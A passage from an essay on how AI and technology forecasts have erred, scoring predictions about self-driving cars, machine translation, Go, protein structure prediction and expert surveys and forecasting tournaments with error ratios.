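|---|---|---|---|
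| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can ride within five years | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | None on sale by 2020 |
| August 2016 | Mark Fields, Ford | A ride service in 2021 using cars without steering wheels or pedals | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
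| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | No such trip by then |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless ride service in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022 |
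| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began paid rides in Austin in June 2025, with a small fleet and an employee in each car |

The people who made these public statements had investors to impress, and engineers were sometimes more careful. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, told an audience in 2016 that newspapers said the cars were either three years away or thirty, and that the truth was a bit of both. He expected the cars to arrive first where the weather was good and the roads were easy, and much later elsewhere.

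That is roughly what happened. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami. Its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. By Waymo's own analysis, they had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

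Waymo's cars still keep to areas that the company has mapped in advance, and they can request advice from remote staff. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past stopped school buses. Later that month a power failure knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Many of the cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, the requests piled up, and stopped cars blocked the streets until Waymo suspended the service.

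### Why a good demonstration misleads

Suppose a car makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles. About 99 out of 100 ten-mile rides will go perfectly, so a journalist who takes one will almost certainly be impressed. Suppose also that the company can't remove the driver until the car makes only one such mistake per million miles. The distance between mistakes then has to grow a thousandfold, although the share of miles without a mistake rises only from 99.9% to 99.9999%. That takes about ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), or ten years if reliability doubles every year. Someone who enjoyed the perfect ride and promised a driverless service in two years would end up with an error ratio of 5, even though the engineers had met no unexpected obstacle.

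The early figures for driving are surprisingly similar to this example. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report how often the car or its test driver ends automatic control. Google's first report, for the period up to November 2015, shows about one such event every 1,240 miles. Waymo's report for 2020 shows one every 29,900 miles, a 24-fold improvement in about five years, or slightly less than one doubling a year. The measure is crude, since most of these events would not have led to a crash and companies had some discretion over what to count. The pace also may not continue, because engineers can fix the common failures first, and the many unrelated failures that remain seldom appear in testing.

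One such rare event led to the end of Cruise's robotaxi business. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Thousands of uneventful rides had provided very little evidence of how the car would behave with a person underneath it. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, partly because regulators said the company had not been open about the dragging. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

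Even if a self-driving car is safe enough, proving it takes a long time. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated how long in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same death rate *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). For that chance to fall to 5%, *n* must be about 3/*r*, or 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and would have to do it without a death. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

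Waymo's 127 million miles are therefore enough to draw some conclusions about serious injuries, which are much more common than deaths, but not about deaths, because human drivers at the 2016 rate would cause only one or two over that distance. Forecasters who estimate only when the technology will work leave out the years needed to demonstrate that it works.

Translation has the same gap between a demonstration and dependable use, but some of its uses tolerate errors. A tourist can live with a clumsily translated menu, so hundreds of millions of people were using machine translation long before it matched professionals. In a contract or a medical leaflet, one serious error may be unacceptable, and Zouhar and colleagues suggest that a single critical failure can destroy a user's trust. Carmakers have no comparable low-stakes use, apart from driver-assistance features that leave a person in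 charge.

The gap also explains less of the delay in translation. The sentences in the 1954 demonstration had been chosen to suit the program, so they did not show even its average performance. Its method could not be extended, so ten doublings would not have made it a good translator. Muehlhauser reports a similar experience from Danny Hillis, who arrived at MIT's AI laboratory as a student in 1974 and recalled that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that". Translation needed new methods, which needed computers and collections of text that did not exist in 1954.

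### What counts as done?

The error ratio for both goals depends heavily on what counts as achieving them. The table uses five years as the prediction for both. That is the longer of Dostert's two figures and the upper limit of Brin's prediction, which was that the years could be counted on one hand.

| Forecast | Standard of success | Reached | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, January 1954 | Translates selected sentences | 1954 | 0 |
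| | Translates one narrow kind of text without editing | 1977 | 4.6 |
| | Usually ranks above a professional at WMT | 2024 | 14 |
| | Dependable on any text | Not yet | At least 14.6 |
| Brin, September 2012 | First ride on public roads with no driver | October 2015 | 0.6 |
| | Driverless service open to the public in one area | October 2020 | 1.6 |
| | Drives anywhere a person can | Not yet | At least 2.8 |

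The 1977 entry is METEO, a Canadian system that translated English weather bulletins into French. Hutchins gives weather reports as an example of the highly restricted subjects in which machine translation can work without human editing. The 2015 ride took place in Austin, where Steve Mahan, who is blind, traveled alone in a Google car with no steering wheel.

Brin spoke of ordinary people experiencing the cars, and the Phoenix service fits that description best. By that measure he was wrong by a factor of 1.6, a modest error for a technology that people often cite as a great failure of forecasting. Musk's million robotaxis and Zimmer's majority of rides were promises about scale, and should be judged more harshly.

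Dostert's wording is harder to match to a milestone. He predicted translation in important areas of several languages, which means more than Canadian weather but less than any text whatever. Google Translate, which opened in 2006 and covered dozens of languages within a few years, is a reasonable match, and it gives a ratio of about 10. Some of that reflects the collapse in funding. Subtracting the whole twenty years after ALPAC is generous, because research continued in other countries, but the ratio is still about 6, so Dostert was much too optimistic even with that allowance.

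Bar-Hillel forecast that machines would never approach qualified translators. His error ratio, the actual wait divided by the predicted wait, is zero because the predicted wait was infinite. He understood the difficulty better than Dostert did, but a reader in 1962 who trusted him for that reason would have ruled out something that took about sixty years.

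## Why did Go and protein structure prediction come sooner than expected?

Experts on the board game Go and on the shapes of proteins made mistakes similar to Bar-Hillel's. They explained the difficulty well, but many expected success to take longer than it did. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google, reached both goals within five years of each other. Both also count as late if measured from an early enough starting date.

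### Forecasts about Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory. Chess programs such as Deep Blue searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with a formula in which a queen was worth nine pawns. Neither the search nor the formula worked for Go. A Go player has about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with 35 in chess, so the number of possible continuations grows much faster. Nobody could write a good scoring formula either, because a stone's value depends on whether the group around it will survive.

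In July 1997, two months after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut told a reporter that it might take a hundred years or even longer for a computer to beat humans at Go. His reason was sensible. According to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), he thought a reasonably intelligent person could learn to beat every existing program in a few months.

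Specialists disagreed about how soon a program would beat the best Go players. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who had worked on game programs since the 1980s, recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that around 2004 he did not expect it in his lifetime. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had helped build Deep Blue, predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that engineers could build a champion-level machine within ten years. In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and estimated four years. In March 2014 Rémi Coulom, whose program Crazy Stone was among the strongest, was asked when a machine would win without a handicap. He guessed "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. In January 2015 Michael Bowling, an expert on computer poker, said five years at most.

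In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo played Fan Hui, the European champion, and won all five formal games. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in Seoul. The table compares each forecast with the date of the match against Lee.

| Forecast made | Forecaster | Expected wait | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | Piet Hut | 100 years or more | 0.19 or less |
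| About 2004 | Jonathan Schaeffer | Longer than his lifetime | Below 1 |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | 10 years at most | At least 0.8 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | 4 years | About 1.2 |
| March 2014 | Rémi Coulom | Maybe 10 years | 0.2 |
| January 2015 | Michael Bowling | 5 years at most | At least 0.2 |

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) wrote in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo, that people had believed such a win was at least a decade away. In its announcement, *AlphaGo* (2016), Google attributed the same estimate to experts. The support for this claim is thin. The paper cites surveys from 2000 and 2002 and the 2014 article that quoted Coulom. Anyone who said "at least a decade" in 2000 or 2002 was right, so the only remaining support is Coulom's reluctant guess, and the table shows that other well-informed people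 came much closer.

### From random games to self-play

The first big improvement came in 2006, when Coulom found a way to do without the scoring formula. To judge a move, his program played the rest of the game many times with random moves for both sides and counted how often it won. If it won 73% of the random games after one move and 54% after another, the first move was probably better. The method, called Monte Carlo tree search, also builds a tree of the moves it has tried, so that it can search the promising ones more deeply.

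The program has to divide its time between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. Gelly and colleagues (2012), in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, describe a common rule, which is to pick the move with the highest value of

W/N + C √(ln T / N)

Here N is the number of random games in which the program has tried the move, W is the number of those it won, T is the total number of games it has played from this position, and C is a constant the programmer chooses. Suppose C is 0.5 and the program has played 110 games. Move A has won 60 of 100, and move B has won 5 of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.11 = 0.71 and B scores 0.50 + 0.34 = 0.84, so the program tries B next, although A has the better record. B's bonus, the 0.34, shrinks as the program tries B more often.

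On a popular Go server, the strongest programs of the older kind had ranked at 6 kyu, a modest amateur level. By 2012 the program Zen ranked at 4 dan, nine grades higher and in the top 5% of the server's players.

Random games are a crude guide, though, and a search that considers every legal move wastes most of its computation. Good players immediately notice a few plausible moves. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a neural network to do something similar, using 29.4 million positions from games between people. It predicted the expert's move 55% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% for some of the strongest programs. Even without looking ahead, it played roughly as well as a tree-search program that examined two million positions per move. The paper appeared in December 2014, nine months after Coulom's guess.

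AlphaGo combined such a network with a second one that judged positions. The first network learned from human games and then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made it more likely to repeat moves from games it won. The second network learned to predict the winner from a position. At first it memorized games, because consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result. The researchers solved this by generating 30 million new self-play games and taking only one position from each.

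During a match, AlphaGo still used tree search, with the first network guiding which moves it explored. To score a new position, the program averaged the second network's estimate with the result of one quick simulated game. The version that used both the estimate and the simulated game won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one.

The last step was to train without human games, and in October 2017 DeepMind described a version that had learned entirely from self-play. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, the top-ranked human, five months earlier (Grace 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*).

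Hsu got the date about right, but for the wrong reasons. He expected a machine that would search perhaps a million times as fast as Deep Blue, and he thought random playouts would not matter much. In its match with Fan Hui, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. An error ratio near 1 therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster understood the problem.

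### Was AlphaGo ahead of the trend?

The paper's remark that AlphaGo came a decade early was about what people had expected. Some commentators took it to mean that AlphaGo was a decade ahead of the trend, but the trend pointed to an earlier date than people expected.

A weaker Go player can start with extra stones on the board, so the number of extra stones a program needed to beat professionals roughly measures the remaining gap. Programs won with nine stones in 2008, seven in 2009, six in 2010, and four in both 2013 and 2014. A straight line through all five results reaches zero in about 2018, roughly three years after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui. Coulom's guess implied 2024. He may have given more weight to the last two results, which showed no progress. Schaeffer and his co-authors also wrote in 2014 that improvement had slowed.

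In 2010, the same method would have given a date almost two years too soon, since a line through the first three results reaches zero at the end of 2013. Neither line is very reliable, because there are few points and the professionals differed in strength. Still, someone using this method would have been a little too optimistic in 2010 and too pessimistic in 2014, with smaller errors than Hut's or Coulom's.

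Part of AlphaGo's lead came from computing power. Silver and colleagues rated several versions on a scale where a gap of 230 points, about one amateur grade, means the stronger player wins 79% of the time. Fan Hui was rated 2908 on that scale.

| Program | Processors | Graphics processors | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 32 | None | 1929 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| AlphaGo | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
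| AlphaGo | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |

AlphaGo was already three or four grades ahead of Crazy Stone on a single machine with two graphics processors, which suggests that DeepMind did not win mainly by buying more hardware. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo was only about 250 points better than Crazy Stone. Additional hardware brought another 960 points, but more than half of these came from adding the second processor. Going from eight processors to 176 added only 250.

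The hardware also needed the right method. When the researchers switched off both networks, AlphaGo's rating on the same 48 processors fell to 1457, well below Crazy Stone's. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, finds that extra processing power also had hardly any effect on older programs between about 2000 and 2006. So one can't neatly divide AlphaGo's lead between ideas and computing, since each was worth much less without the other.

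Training also took a lot of computing, about four weeks on 50 graphics processors for the main stages. The amount available for such work grew 300,000-fold between the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 and the self-taught Go program of 2017, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*.

DeepMind also used more people. Crazy Stone was mainly one man's work over more than seven years, while 15 to 20 people built AlphaGo. About a year before the match with Fan Hui, researchers at a meeting on game AI generally agreed that Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go by making a serious effort. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been reasonable for the few small teams he knew. If so, his mistake was mainly about who would work on the problem rather than how hard it was.

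### The protein problem

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain is often several hundred amino acids long, and it folds into a particular shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from genes, but finding the shape can take months or years of laboratory work. The goal of protein structure prediction is to compute the shape from the order.

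Experiments by the biochemist Christian Anfinsen around 1960 gave people reason to think that a protein's shape could be predicted from its amino acid sequence. He used chemicals to unfold an enzyme, and when he removed them, it folded back into its working form without help. The order of its amino acids therefore had to be enough to determine its shape. In his 1972 Nobel lecture, Anfinsen suggested that predicting protein shapes in advance was becoming more realistic.

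Cyrus Levinthal, a molecular biologist, explained in 1969 why searching through every possible shape of a protein would fail. If each of 100 links in a chain could take only three positions, the chain would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47, which is too many for any computer to try. Real proteins fold in seconds or less, so they must have a shortcut, but researchers did not know how to copy it.

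For years it was also hard to tell whether anyone was making progress. A researcher who tests a method on proteins with known shapes can easily tune it, even by accident, to give the known answers. In 1994 John Moult and his colleagues started a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) to prevent this. Every two years the organizers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just found or will soon find, but have not published. Teams predict each protein's shape from the order of its amino acids alone, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

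The main score runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and find the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct places (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). The score is the average of the four percentages. If 30% of the amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the prediction scores 70. Moult treated a score of about 90 as comparable to laboratory accuracy.

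The hardest targets are proteins that do not resemble any with a known shape. For these, the best team's median score stayed at about 40 or below in all six contests from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind entered in 2018 with AlphaFold and scored about 59. In 2020 its successor, AlphaFold 2, scored 87, and its median for all targets was 92.4. Its typical error in the position of the chain's backbone was just under 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

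### What the specialists had expected

Scores had stayed around 40 for ten years, which gave researchers no basis for predicting when the problem would be solved. Some experienced researchers had almost given up hope. Janet Thornton, who had worked on protein structure since the 1970s, said after the 2020 contest that she had begun to think nobody would solve the problem in her lifetime. Because she said this after the result, it is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded beforehand.

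Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who was building his own prediction systems, made a forecast in a blog post about the 2018 contest. He estimated that the field had advanced about twice as much as it usually did between contests. If that pace continued, he wrote, two more contests, or four years, might be enough to get the overall shapes of proteins right. It took one contest, so his error ratio was about 1/2, and the result was also more accurate than the one he described.

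As in Go, the forecasts became much better once neural networks had shown a first result, but by then little time was left before the goal was reached. A biologist deciding in 2010 whether to spend a career on structure prediction did not yet have AlQuraishi's estimate, and the contest scores available that year would have suggested a very long wait.

### What AlphaFold needed

AlphaFold 2 learned from examples rather than searching through Levinthal's shapes or simulating the forces that fold a chain. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which laboratories had been adding their results since 1971. Building that archive took an enormous amount of work by other people, so nobody could have trained AlphaFold 2 in Anfinsen's time, whatever computers they had.

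AlphaFold also used related proteins from other species. Suppose two amino acids far apart on the chain touch each other in the folded shape. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Over millions of years, such pairs tend to change together. By comparing thousands of versions of a protein, researchers can guess which parts touch without knowing the forces involved. Other researchers had developed this idea before DeepMind, and it accounts for much of the improvement just before 2018. AlphaFold 2 processed the related sequences together with a developing map of the distances between amino acids, using each to correct the other, and then produced coordinates for the atoms.

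The third factor was a clear score. The researchers could automatically compare every prediction with a known structure, try many designs, and keep the ones that worked. Go has the same advantage, because a computer can determine who won a finished game with very little computation.

These ingredients also limited what the system could do. Its accuracy dropped sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. It generally gave one fixed shape, although many proteins switch between several and some have no stable shape. It did not reliably predict how a single mutation would change a protein. It also did not explain how the chain reaches its final form, which was Levinthal's question. DeepMind extended later versions to groups of proteins and to other molecules, such as DNA and drugs, but predicting a final structure is a narrower goal than understanding folding.

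It was still the goal CASP had set, and the predictions were useful. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors in 2020, had spent about ten years trying to work out one protein's structure from his laboratory's data. With AlphaFold 2's prediction, his group solved the structure in half an hour.

### Early for whom?

Judged only by how long they took, neither Go nor protein structure prediction seems early. Almost half a century passed between Anfinsen's Nobel lecture and AlphaFold 2. Grace dates the first Go program to 1968, 48 years before Lee Sedol's defeat, whereas chess took forty years from Simon's forecast.

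Few of the pioneers gave dates, but some later optimists did. In December 1999 IBM announced that it would spend $100 million on a supercomputer for simulating how proteins fold, and expected to build it in about five years. IBM promised only the machine, but anyone who expected structure prediction to be solved in five years was too optimistic by a factor of 4.

In 1997, the programmer Darren Cook bet that a Go program would beat the computer scientist John Tromp, a good amateur player, by the end of 2010. Tromp won the match in December 2010 by four games to none. The program Zen beat him in January 2012, so Cook was slightly too optimistic, with an error ratio of about 1.1. Hut, judging the same weak programs in 1997, was too pessimistic by a factor of at least 5. They were predicting different levels of play, but Zen's win over Tromp came only four years before AlphaGo's win over Lee.

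The direction of an error can also change even when nobody's opinion does. Suppose a Go expert said every year that a computer victory was ten years away. Measured against March 2016, the expert's 1986 forecast would have an error ratio of 3, the 1996 forecast a ratio of 2, and the 2014 forecast a ratio of 0.2. The 2006 forecast would be exactly right. The expert would therefore look overconfident for the first twenty years and overcautious for the next ten.

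Accounts of a breakthrough usually quote the most recent forecasts, and most of those, like the 2054 estimate for mathematics, are for dates still in the future. A breakthrough may therefore come ten years earlier than recent forecasts predicted but decades later than earlier experts expected.

Selective quotation does not explain everything, because Hut in 1997 and Schaeffer around 2004 made their forecasts well over a decade before the event and still expected too long a wait. At least some people therefore overestimated the difficulty of Go. The evidence that people overestimated the difficulty of protein structure prediction is weaker. The clearest dated forecast, AlQuraishi's, was too long by only two years, and researchers in the 1970s who shared Anfinsen's hopes would probably have been surprised that it took until 2020.

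## Which way do large sets of scored forecasts err?

People remember the forecasts about chess, Go and self-driving cars because the outcomes surprised somebody, so those forecasts are a poor sample. A fairer test is to score every forecast in a set. Researchers have done this for published predictions, surveys, forecasting tournaments and one detailed scenario. The direction of the error depends on what people were forecasting and when.

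### Ninety-five dates for one goal

The oldest set is a collection of 257 published predictions about AI. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organization that worried early about advanced AI, found them by searching the literature since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed the 95 that gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint if an author gave a range and the stated year if an author gave a year with even odds.

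Sixty-two of the dates came from experts and 33 from journalists, writers and other amateurs. Experts often disagreed by fifty years. Their most common prediction was that human-level AI lay 16 to 25 years ahead. Twenty-one experts and 13 amateurs chose that range. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and those had clustered in much the same way. Armstrong and Sotala also tested an old joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The predictions did not fit the joke, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

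They saw no sign that expertise improves such forecasts. Experts tend to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and forecasters can't get that feedback about a machine that has not been built.

The collection can't show which way forecasters lean, though. All 95 dates are for the same goal, which nobody has reached, so we can tell that a date was too soon once it passes, but can't yet tell whether any was too distant. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, a forecast made in 2005 for 2045 would have an error ratio of 25/40, or about 0.6, and one made in 2005 for 2020 would have one of 25/15, or about 1.7. The balance between the two kinds of error would depend mostly on when that one goal is reached.

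The forecasters were also less varied than their number suggests. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from the collection and found that about 70% came from three groups. Five were by the founders of AI, 18 by a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 by people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. The people who gathered the collection were working for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, and the institute had also created the website where most of the interviews appeared. They found only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, all of which extrapolated computing power until it matched an estimate for the human brain. People searching in other circles might have found forecasts with quite different dates.

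### Asking everyone the same questions

A survey avoids this problem by asking researchers who would never publish a forecast. Katja Grace's project AI Impacts has run the largest series, inviting people who have published at leading machine-learning venues. The 2016 and 2022 rounds covered two venues each and drew 352 and 738 answers, and the 2023 round covered six and drew 2,778. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the newest round, and its subtitle ends "sooner than we thought".

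About a fifth of invitees replied to the survey in 2016, and 17% did in 2022. Those who reply may have unusual views, but the rates are good for this kind of survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* compares the 2023 round with another team's larger survey, which had a response rate of only 4%.

For each goal, a respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, for example 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points and then combine the curves. The headline date is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the combining involve judgment. Suppose one researcher is sure that a goal will be reached within ten years and another is sure that it will take at least ninety. The average of their curves climbs to 50% by year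 ten and stays there until year ninety, so a tiny change in the method could move the headline date by eighty years. Real answers overlap far more, but the published dates are still less precise than they look.

The wording of the question matters even more. Grace asks some people when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines will be able to do so in every occupation, which is nearly the same thing. In 2016 the median answers were 2061 and 2138, or 45 and 122 years away. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports medians of 2047 and 2116 for the 2023 round. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the 2022 answer to the same question. Whenever human-level AI arrives, the 2016 survey's error ratio will differ by a factor of 2.7 between the two wordings, so the headline dates are a poor basis for measuring bias.

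### Thirty-two milestones, two panels

The surveys also cover narrower goals, and many of those forecasts can be checked against outcomes. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (June 2023), the writer Scott Alexander checked the researchers' median dates for 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker.

By his count, the 2016 panel had no bias, since six milestones came earlier than it predicted and six came later. It correctly predicted 2023 for the essay. It was badly wrong only about the video game Angry Birds, where it had been 90% sure that machines would beat the best players by then.

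The even split between early and late milestones is a little uncertain. The six late milestones appear to be those that nobody had reached by 2023, with errors of a year or less counted as correct. Two of the early ones were making a 3D model from a video and transcribing accented speech. Alexander's table for the 2016 panel lists both as reached, but his table for the 2022 panel lists them as unreached. Without them, the count would be four early and six late, which still shows no clear tendency in either direction.

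The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did much worse. Nine of the milestones had been reached by the time Alexander graded them, all sooner than the panel expected. Eight were reached before the date by which the panel gave them a 10% chance. An AI had beaten a World Series of Poker champion in 2019, yet the panel put that milestone in 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and reached five milestones that the panel had expected to take four to ten years, so the error ratios are between 1/16 and 1/40.

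However, the count of nine milestones early and none late overstates the bias. The 2022 panel's earliest median date was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by June 2023. At least three of the nine had also been reached before the survey, and mistakes about those show that researchers don't follow each other's work closely, rather than that they lack foresight. The dates by which the panel gave milestones a 10% chance of being reached are stronger evidence of bias. If those dates had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever have arrived before them, but eight had already done so within a year.

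The panel was also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the goals. The correlation between the expected and actual orders was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The researchers had expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but the best human players were still beating it in 2023.

### A familiar distance into the future

Alexander suspects that most respondents never worked out a date. A researcher who builds vision programs has no model of when a computer will write a bestseller, and may just pick a number of years that sounds reasonable. For human-level AI many people pick thirty years, a habit nicknamed Platt's law after the writer Charles Platt. Thirty years is far enough away that nobody asks which current project will succeed, and near enough to interest the audience. For a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, six years may serve the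 same purpose. The same answer can then look farsighted in one survey and badly wrong in the next, as with the imaginary Go expert who always says ten years.

If researchers were estimating calendar dates and had learned nothing new, their dates should have stayed the same between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. If they were giving a fixed number of years from the present, the dates should have slipped by six years. The median slip was three years, halfway between the two. Only about 6% of the 2022 respondents had also answered in 2016, so this is mostly a comparison of different researchers.

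Three dates, however, moved much earlier: by 29 years for proving a theorem worthy of a top mathematics journal, by 24 for matching the best competitors in the Putnam (a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates), and by 14 for writing a bestselling novel. Researchers had evidently noticed that these areas were changing.

Events since 2023 show that three more milestones have been met. Several systems outranked professional translators at WMT in 2024, so machines had presumably passed the level of a fluent amateur by then. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, where the best student scored 90. The Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is far above the standard for a top journal. The table also includes the history essay for comparison.

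| Milestone | Reached | 2016 panel | Error ratio | 2022 panel | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 1.0 | 2025 | 0.3 |
| Translation as good as a fluent amateur's | 2024 | 2023 | 1.1 | 2027 | 0.4 |
| Matching the best Putnam competitors | 2025 | 2051 | 0.3 | 2027 | 0.6 |
| Theorem worthy of a top journal | 2026 | 2066 | 0.2 | 2037 | 0.3 |

The 2016 panel now looks less accurate. It predicted waits of up to about seven years well, but it overestimated the two long waits in mathematics by factors of four and five. As with other recent long-range forecasts, though, only overestimates could have shown up by now. Some of the 2022 panel's dates have now passed, so its forecasts can also turn out to be too early. It gave 2024 for Angry Birds and 2025 for beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft. If people still win at either, that forecast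 was wrong in the opposite direction from the other nine.

### Tournaments

Unlike survey respondents, Metaculus forecasters gain or lose points when a question settles, and the site gives more weight to people with good records when it combines their answers. Their forecasts about AI are informative, but less so than usual. Alexander cites a comparison of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, which measured how much the site's forecasts improved on a simple rule based on past frequencies. The improvement was 0.88 on the AI questions and 1.25 overall.

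In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, with prize money. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored the 69 of its 111 questions that had settled by June 2023. Each forecast was a probability distribution over some number, such as a benchmark score, and Prieto calculated how much probability it had given to values below the true one. These probabilities will spread evenly between 0 and 1 if forecasters are unbiased, but too many will be near 1 if forecasters expect too little progress.

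The forecasts showed no overall bias across all 69 questions, but when Prieto sorted the questions by subject, he found opposite biases that had canceled out. Forecasters had expected too little progress on benchmarks, and too much growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers. He doubts that all of these results reflect AI progress. Some of the questions about computing power concerned a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in any six months depends on conference deadlines. Still, forecasters can underestimate AI systems' benchmark scores while overestimating other trends in the same field.

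Forecasts for distant goals were much less stable. The Metaculus date for one version of general AI began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Alexander says forecasters then added back about 15 years for no obvious reason. The date dropped sharply again in April 2022. The measured error would therefore vary greatly depending on which month's forecast was used.

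The largest test of superforecasters on AI began in 2022, in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament about threats to humanity. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and climate change. Of the 172 questions, 38 had settled when the institute published its first results. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability they gave to what happened.

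| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The average was 9.7% for superforecasters and 24.6% for experts. Much the same advances in language models lay behind all four outcomes, so they should not be counted as four independent surprises. But both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much and the median expert 60 times as much. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also stayed more expensive than either group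 predicted.

Over all the settled questions, individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was a good deal more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. Many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, which suit such rules, so this does not prove that extending the trend would have predicted the Olympiad result. Extending the trend had also worked fairly well for Go.

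### People who expected fast progress

These forecasters may have underestimated AI because few of them followed it closely. The 421 people who answered the AI Digest's survey at the start of 2025 did. Most found the survey through the website's newsletter or X posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

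| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
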